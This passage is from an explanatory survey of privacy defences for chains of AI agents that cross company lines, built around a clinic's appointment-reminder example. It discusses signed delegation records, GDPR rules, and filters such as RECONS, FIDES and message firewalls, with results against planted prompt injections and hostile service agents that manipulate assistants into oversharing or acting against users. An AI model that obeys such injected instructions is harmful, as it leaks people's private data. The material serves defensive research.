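If the patient's agent signed the EUR 120 limit with its private key, the hospital and the insurer could both check the signature with the public key, and neither could alter the limit without invalidating the signature. The hospital could still sign a request for EUR 9,000, but it couldn't forge the agent's authorization for that amount.

That would establish who set the original limit, but the insurer would still have to compare the limit with the request. If it checked only that the signatures were genuine, a dishonest hospital could attach the valid EUR 120 authorization to a signed request for EUR 9,000 and get paid. Donno and colleagues recommend both a signature, to catch a forged limit, and a comparison of each step's permissions, to catch a widened one.

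Public-key signatures take longer to compute than HMACs. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, signing with RSA, an older public-key method, took 458 microseconds, against 2.8 for an HMAC. That difference hardly matters in a chain of language models. The whole NTNU prototype, which uses newer signatures, added a median of about 5 milliseconds of local processing, excluding network time. The message grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes. Getting separate companies to manage one another's keys is likely to be harder in practice, and the NTNU researchers set up the keys in advance for four known participants.

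### Signed records of each handover

Several other designs are meant to make the chain verifiable. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) starts with a person's authorization and adds an entry for each handover. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses tokens that each agent can extend with narrower permissions. SAGA registers agents and controls which pairs may communicate.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, add a second signature to each handover between companies. If only the company receiving the work signs the record, someone who steals its private key can invent a handover from any clinic, and the record will look valid. If the clinic must sign too, the thief needs both keys to forge the record.

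The software that runs each agent also signs a fingerprint of everything the agent releases. If B sent C a diagnosis, an investigator who had the message could prove that it came from the clinic's system. The signature wouldn't have stopped the message, and Liu and Yu say their design provides evidence for use after an incident.

| Design | What it adds | Covers several handovers | Checks that authority narrows | Main gap |
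|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Registered agents and access rules for each pair | No | No | Doesn't trace authority back to its origin |
| HDP | A record that starts with a person's authorization | Yes | Leaves this to the application | Doesn't cover stolen keys |
| AIP | Tokens that agents can extend and narrow | Yes | Yes | Delegating company doesn't countersign |
| Liu and Yu | Signatures from both companies and on each output | Yes | No | Gives evidence, but doesn't enforce permissions |

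The entries combine comparisons by Donno and colleagues and by Liu and Yu. Each group chose criteria that its own work does well on. Nobody has tested the four designs against the same attacks.

Liu and Yu's tests suggest that the second signature adds little delay. In a small workflow that used A2A, MCP and a real language model, all 30 tasks with signed records passed verification. They took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 for tasks without records. In a larger test across three data centre zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed. But the delegating company has to be online to sign, and if it doesn't answer, the handover fails. Each record also includes the chain's length, which makes a missing entry detectable but doesn't limit how long the chain can get.

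These records would let A learn about C if B attached them to the appointment confirmation, but a dishonest B could leave them out. B could paste the patient's details into a message to an unregistered agent, then send A a validly signed confirmation that lists no other agent.

#### Permission to add another company

Article 28 of the EU's GDPR already regulates part of this chain. The law calls the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf a processor. A processor needs the controller's written authorization before it engages another processor. The authorization may be specific, for one named company, or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller about planned changes so that the controller can object. The new company must accept the same data protection obligations, and the first processor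 remains liable to the controller if the new company fails to meet them.

The clinic is normally the controller and the reminder vendor is its processor, so the vendor needs the clinic's authorization before it sends patients' phone numbers to a subcontractor. The article doesn't give patients a veto over the clinic's choice of vendor. Other parts of the GDPR entitle patients to know who receives their data, but naming a general category such as "messaging providers" is often enough.

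When the vendor delegates to a subcontractor, Liu and Yu's design collects signatures from those two companies, but Article 28 requires authorization from the clinic, one step earlier in the chain. A technical version of the legal rule would also need the clinic's signature, or a signed list of subcontractors the clinic has already approved. The list seems more practical, because an agent that picks a subcontractor from its card in a few seconds can't wait for a lawyer to review the choice.

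### When a safe halt strands the user

These checks protect the user by blocking actions, but blocking an action partway through a task can cost the user money. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment. The assistant is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed, and to send only the required documents. It pays the deposit and then hands the document collection to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor detects that this request exceeds the assistant's permissions and ends the process. The user's data is safe, but the application is unfinished, so they lose the deposit and receive only an error message.

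A person in the same position could negotiate, complain to a manager, or decide that the flat is worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman object that the monitor makes this decision without asking. They would keep the checks just as strict, but require every token that can commit the user to a real cost to include an action that limits the loss, such as releasing held money or cancelling a pending charge. The issuer would choose this action when it creates the token. The action has to be in the token because the token passes between the companies, while the letting agency's agent never sees the assistant's plan.

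They admit this wouldn't recover the deposit, because the token can't oblige the agency to return it. They propose that before a halt that would cause a permanent loss, the system should briefly tell the user what has happened and what is at stake, and let the user decide whether to halt.

The user may be asleep when the summary arrives. The choice may also reward the agent that overreached. A dishonest agency could take the deposit and then demand the bank history, knowing that many people would rather hand over the history than lose the money. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking for the complete list of documents before it pays, though the agency might still change the list.

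Bhatia and Neuman also warn that if their remedy makes mistakes easy to undo, developers may take less care to prevent them. They therefore suggest that every reversal count against the reputation of the agent that caused it. They haven't built the system or measured this effect, and they leave open which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy. Their basic complaint is still sound, because if a check stopped the clinic's reminder when B included too many fields, and nobody sent a shorter one, a patient with epilepsy might miss the appointment.

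### Data that B has already sent

If the clinic adopts all of this, C's token opens only three fields of one patient's record, works only for C, and expires in a minute. Both companies sign the handover, and the patient can revoke it at any time. But B can still mention the patient's epilepsy when it writes to C, and every check will pass.

Revoking C's token a second later would stop its next request to the clinic, but the diagnosis would already be on the vendor's servers, possibly in a log or a backup. The token's expiry time doesn't apply to the message. Keeping the diagnosis from C requires examining or restricting what B writes before B sends it.

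## Filters and rules that follow the data

A filter between the clinic's agent, B, and the vendor's agent, C, would have to recognise the diagnosis in B's message, determine that C isn't allowed to see it, and remove it without spoiling the reminder. Ogundoyin and Ikram, whose experiments traced private data to newly added agents, also built a filter called RECONS that performs these steps separately.

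### Filtering each message by its recipient

RECONS first detects private values. Pattern matching finds items with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and a small model is used to detect less regular ones. A larger language model then searches free text for information that can be recognized only from its meaning, such as a health condition someone mentions in passing. RECONS then decides whether the recipient may have each value. A diagnosis can therefore go to B and not to C, whereas an ordinary redaction tool would treat both messages alike.

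If the recipient isn't authorized to see the value, RECONS transforms it. It encrypts an account number into another string of the same format, so that later software still accepts it, and it replaces a given name with the same pseudonym each time. For information like a diagnosis, it has a model reword the passage, and it deletes the information if rewording fails. Rewording can be hard, and in one case the detector still counted "pending legal matter" as disclosing a harassment lawsuit.

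The main test used 405 scenarios, with 34,581 places where a private value needed protection and 303 where the rules permitted disclosure:

| Filter | Protected values still exposed | Permitted disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction of everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
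| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

(The zero in the top row looks like a mistake, since a system that changes nothing should keep every permitted disclosure.)

RECONS exposed about as much as blanket redaction and kept far more of what recipients were supposed to get. But the recipient check seems to have contributed little. A fixed list of permitted fields, which ignores who is receiving them, exposed only 0.56 percentage points more and kept every permitted disclosure. The 94.1% figure is a rough estimate, because only 10 of the 405 scenarios had a field that the rules allowed anyone to disclose.

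Detection was the main weakness. Of the 10,116 exposures that remained, RECONS had never flagged 95.5%, so better decisions or rewording couldn't have prevented them. The share still exposed was 17.6% for values such as names and addresses, 23.3% for values with a fixed format, and 55.7% for values that depend on context, which include diagnoses. During development, one added rule raised the detection of local phone numbers from 19.6% to 99.3%, but nobody can write a rule for every way of hinting at epilepsy. At the clinic, the filter would often miss the diagnosis but reliably catch the phone number, which C needs.

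Ogundoyin and Ikram didn't measure how many tasks the agents completed. On an automated measure of preserved meaning, blanket redaction scored 99.3% and RECONS scored 83.5%. Blanket redaction had removed most of the permitted information, and the researchers don't treat its higher score as evidence that it is more useful.

### Labels that travel with the data

The clinic labels the diagnosis when it leaves the record system, so the clinic doesn't have to recognise the diagnosis later. But if every message carries the labels of everything B's model has read, B can't send C even a phone number after reading one diagnosis.

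*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns something more restricted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a placeholder, such as "record_0.diagnosis". The model can give the placeholder to another tool, and FIDES fills in the value. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. A message may go out only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read all of it.

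At the clinic, B's model would look up the patient and see a placeholder instead of the diagnosis. To choose a doctor, it would ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the diagnosis and pick a specialty. FIDES can force the second model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, so with eight specialties the answer carries at most three bits. B would pass the answer, still as a placeholder, to the calendar and get a free slot. When B wrote to C, it wouldn't have the diagnosis in its context. If it put the placeholder in the message, the check would fail, because the vendor isn't one of the diagnosis's permitted readers.

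But the appointment time depended on the diagnosis, so FIDES would also stop B from sending it to C unless the clinic wrote a rule that releases it.

FIDES also doesn't try to hide what an observer can learn from B's choice of actions. If the clinic used a particular vendor only for epilepsy patients, any message to that vendor would reveal the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would essentially mean forbidding agents from taking any publicly visible action after using a secret.

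#### What label checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either.

The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which made perfect protection much easier. A clinic would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The test also provides little evidence about honest oversharing, because FIDES hid data from the model only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

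The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the shares that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The averages are 84%, 42% and 50%, so FIDES recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the checks. It did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 understood how to use the placeholders. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose less.

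CaMeL, a related system from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses a planning model that writes the plan as code. According to Costa and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES both build on the idea of letting a separate model read untrusted text. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* objects that both systems assume the right actions follow from trusted sources, such as the user's request. This assumption works less well when an outside agent has a legitimate say in what happens next. For example, if C replied that the patient's number can't receive texts and suggested a phone call, B should take the suggestion seriously even though it comes from an untrusted source.

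### Judging the whole route before release

A different approach is to check everywhere the plan could send the diagnosis before deciding whether to release it. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, call their version Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, which applies the usual contextual integrity test to a whole chain of handovers.

Each node in the task graph represents an agent and its part of the job, and each arrow represents a planned handover and the terms that apply to it. An arrow from B to C means that, under the plan, B should send C something for this task, not just that B could reach C's server.

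The system also keeps a disclosure history for each recipient. Suppose B has already sent C the clinic's timetable, which shows that the epilepsy specialist works only on Tuesday mornings. An appointment time of "Tuesday at 10:30" would then reveal the diagnosis, so the system should block it, although it would otherwise have allowed it.

For information of type *a* about person *d*, with a planned route P, the rule is

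TGCI = ⋀ CI(*d*, *u*, *v*, *a*, terms | history of *v*), for every handover from *u* to *v* in P

Each CI is 1 if the handover is proper and 0 if it isn't, and ⋀ means that the result is 1 only if every CI is 1. A language model judges each handover against written norms. For the patient's phone number, the handovers from A to B and from B to C are both proper, so the result is 1. For the diagnosis, the handover from A to B is proper but the one from B to C isn't, so the result is 0.

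In Full-Scope mode, the system would withhold the diagnosis, insurance number and home address from B because C comes later in the plan, whether or not B would have passed them on. C would receive nothing improper, but B couldn't choose a doctor, bill the insurer or complete the registration form. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried a similar rule in RECONS that blocked a value if its recipient had any path to an unauthorized agent. The rule wrongly blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures, and they left it out of the filter.

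Auto-Region mode suits the clinic much better. The system follows the arrows from the source as long as each handover is proper, so the diagnosis can reach B. It then places a gate between B and C. The gate splits B's message into short claims and checks each one for the diagnosis. It should catch not only the word "epilepsy" but also any claim that implies the diagnosis or follows from it, such as "the patient has a neurological condition". The gate deletes any such claim and checks the message again. If it can't make the message safe, it blocks the message.

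This is an easier job than RECONS has, since the gate knows exactly which fact to look for.

#### The test on MAPLE-Bench

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, MAPLE-Bench, with 144 cases from healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. In each case, four agents answer five multiple-choice questions from a memory of 30 invented items, and an attacker controls one or two of the agents. For the main results, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the disclosures:

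| What the system checks | Unauthorized disclosures per run | Different items reaching attackers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| First release only | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| Every handover, one at a time | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Whole route, Auto-Region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Whole route, Full-Scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

The paper's main claim is that the two modes cut unauthorized disclosures by 85.8% and 94.1% while keeping 96.1% and 93.6% of the accuracy. Those figures compare the modes with a check on the first release only. The cuts are about 76% and 90% against a more demanding baseline, a check on every handover. The first count also includes repeated disclosures of the same item. The cuts are about 65% and 84% when measured by the number of different items that reached attackers.

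That is still much better than making the same judgement at each handover. One likely reason is that the judge makes mistakes, and it doesn't have to judge an item again at later handovers if the item never enters the chain.

The small loss of accuracy is harder to apply to the clinic. Only 7 of the 30 items in each case help to answer the questions, so a filter can withhold most of the memory without affecting the score. Full-Scope's accuracy was only two points below Auto-Region's, which suggests that few of the useful items are like the diagnosis, which one agent needs but the next isn't allowed to have. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, the two modes kept only 79.7% to 87.6% of the accuracy. The judging also uses many tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes). Auto-Region used about 133,000 per run, and Full-Scope used about 144,500, partly because agents repeated requests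 that weren't met.

The method assumes that the plan doesn't change during the task and that every message and memory lookup passes through the monitoring system. Both assumptions are reasonable inside one company. But the patient's assistant, A, can't draw the graph, because A2A doesn't reveal that C exists. The clinic can draw its own part, but its disclosure history for C won't include what a pharmacy has told the same vendor.

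### Controlling what crosses to another company

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues designed the two filters in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* for conversations with an outside company's agent. One restricts what that agent can say, and the other restricts what the user's own assistant knows.

For incoming messages, a language model converts the outside agent's text into a fixed set of fields, such as a price, a date or a room type. Ordinary code then removes any field or value that isn't on the permitted list. Names can't come from a fixed list, so the code replaces them with labels such as "hotel_1" and restores them in the reply. A made-up deadline or an emotional appeal never reaches the assistant because there is no field for it. If C asked B, "Is this the epilepsy review?", B wouldn't see the question unless the clinic had created a field for it.

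The outgoing filter makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it. A home address might become "the Paris area", and a list of medicines might become "has a food allergy". The outside agent then can't persuade the assistant to reveal the exact address, because the assistant doesn't have it.

The researchers tested the firewalls on ConVerse, a benchmark of hostile service agents that Gomaa and Abdelnabi helped create. With GPT-5, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84% to 10%, and of attempts to make the assistant act against the user's wishes from 60% to 3%. The assistants completed their tasks as well as before, and sometimes better. This is the most encouraging result for a chain that crosses company boundaries, although a 10% success rate for privacy attacks is still high.

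The firewalls' rules are based on what a normal conversation looks like. A language model writes them from earlier conversations, and each type of task needs its own set. This is practical for appointment reminders, which are nearly all alike, but not for a general assistant that has to read whatever it finds on the web. The clinic would also have to treat booking and sending reminders as separate tasks. B needs the exact diagnosis for booking, and if the diagnosis is still in its context when it sends reminders, the outgoing filter doesn't protect it.

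#### Rewriting the request

In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) train a small model to rewrite a user's request before it goes to a more powerful model run by someone else. The small model keeps a sensitive detail only if the task requires it. For example, it should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for a program that renames files. A model on the user's side then combines the powerful model's reply with the original request.

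The researchers marked the necessary and unnecessary details in their training examples. During training, a rewrite that reveals any unnecessary detail scores −1. Any other rewrite scores higher the more necessary details it keeps, and loses points for excess length. The model learned to copy nearly everything when trained without the −1 penalty, and to send almost nothing when trained without the reward for necessary details.

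On new requests, 8.0% of general rewrites and 4.2% of medical ones still contained an unnecessary detail. With an 8-billion-parameter model on the user's side, the system answered 66.7% of medical questions correctly, compared with 60.7% when that model worked alone. GPT-4o answered 79.5% correctly when it received the full question, so protecting privacy lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

A separate language-model judge gave a much worse result. It found some kind of privacy leak in 68.4% of the rewrites, most often a combination of details that might identify someone. The three methods that Huang and colleagues compared with theirs did even worse, at 70.4% to 86.2%. The judge may have counted sensitive details that the task required, so the true figure could be well below 68.4%, but relying on the 8.0% alone would be unwise. In 6.6% of cases, the rewriter also added a sensitive detail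 that the original didn't support, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart.

This method determines what one recipient needs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model what the recipient shares afterwards. If A used it, A might remove a remark about the patient losing their job but would keep the epilepsy diagnosis because B needs it. To hide the diagnosis from C, the clinic would have to run its own rewriter.

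### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues, who varied how much a data-holding agent trusts the agent requesting data, also tested two defences. The first splits sensitive information among several agents, so that a requester needs parts from at least a set number of them to reconstruct it. If three agents hold parts and two parts are needed, a careless answer from one agent wouldn't reveal the whole secret. The second adds a guardian agent, which checks each answer against a policy and against the minimum information the task requires. It can then allow, shorten or refuse the answer, or ask for verification.

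The table shows how often the answer contained more than the minimum:

| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, splitting | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, splitting | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Both defences helped considerably at high trust, but more than a third of answers still revealed too much. At low trust, splitting made the figures worse. Xu and colleagues explain that the holders had to exchange extra messages, and that the study's strict measure counted some harmless details in those messages as exposure. If so, the measure is too strict to show how much real harm splitting did. With Llama, the guardian also did slightly worse than no defence at low and medium trust.

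Splitting suits a password better than a diagnosis, because B needs the whole word "epilepsy" to choose a doctor and can then forward it. Separating the booking from the reminder would help the clinic more, but the study didn't test that, or any case in which the requester passed the answer on.

### What each defence needs

These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. It is more useful for the clinic to compare what it would have to prepare for each defence and whether that defence would still work when C belongs to another company.

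| Defence | What it needs in advance | Effect on completed work | When C belongs to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECONS | Rules for who may receive each field | Not measured | Can filter B's message before it leaves |
| FIDES | Labels on the data and rules for each tool | GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks, against 84% without protection | Can block B's message, but the labels don't bind C |
| CaMeL | A request that is enough to plan from | No figure given here | Works poorly if C has a say in the plan |
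| Task-Graph Contextual Integrity | The full plan, written norms and each recipient's history | Kept 94% to 96% of accuracy in the main test | The gate before C can work, but C's history is incomplete |
| Message firewalls | Examples of conversations for each type of task | About the same or better | Designed for this |
| Rewriting requests | Examples with the necessary details marked | Medical accuracy of 67%, against 80% without protection | Can limit what C receives, not what it passes on |
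| Splitting secrets | A useful way to divide the information | No reliable figure | Helps only if C can't collect enough parts |
| Guardian agent | A policy on the minimum necessary | No reliable figure | Can supervise B, but not C |

Almost every defence here requires somebody to decide beforehand what C should receive. For reminders, a few lines of code that release only three fields are enough, with no need to detect a diagnosis or judge a message. The more elaborate methods are for jobs where nobody can list the fields in advance, but their labels, norms and examples are also hardest to get right for those jobs.

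The patient has less control than the clinic over what reaches C. A can withhold what B doesn't need, but B needs the diagnosis, so A can't keep it from C by filtering its own messages. A has to rely on the clinic to run a filter between B and C.

### Data that C already holds

None of these defences can take back a diagnosis that C already has in readable form. C can copy the text without its label, and the clinic can't see how many copies there are. The clinic can require deletion in the contract, but Notion's experience with Fireworks shows that a vendor can break such a promise without its client noticing, and even an honest vendor can't delete stolen copies.

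Encryption can help only until C decrypts the data. If the clinic sent C an encrypted file and kept the key, the clinic could later destroy the key and make the file useless. RECONS's encryption of account numbers works similarly. C could carry an encrypted insurance number to the insurer without being able to read it. This wouldn't work for the phone number, which C has to read to send the text.

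It is safest to withhold anything C doesn't have to read. A reminder could give the time and a link to the clinic's website, where the patient logs in to see which doctor the appointment is with and what to bring. The vendor would then never hold those details, and the clinic could change or remove them at any time.

Sometimes C needs the diagnosis, for instance if the vendor sends each patient instructions for their condition. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the computer's owner can't normally read. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program, which the clinic can check before releasing the key to the data. If the program is written to send the instructions and keep nothing, the vendor can provide the service without seeing the diagnosis. This comes close to the confined program that Lampson wanted in 1973, and it gives the clinic some evidence that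 another company's computer will follow the rules.

The clinic would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and examine the program. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring things like timing, which is the kind of covert channel Lampson described. The program's output also has to leave the sealed memory, so if the text message tells the patient to bring their seizure diary, the phone company can read it.
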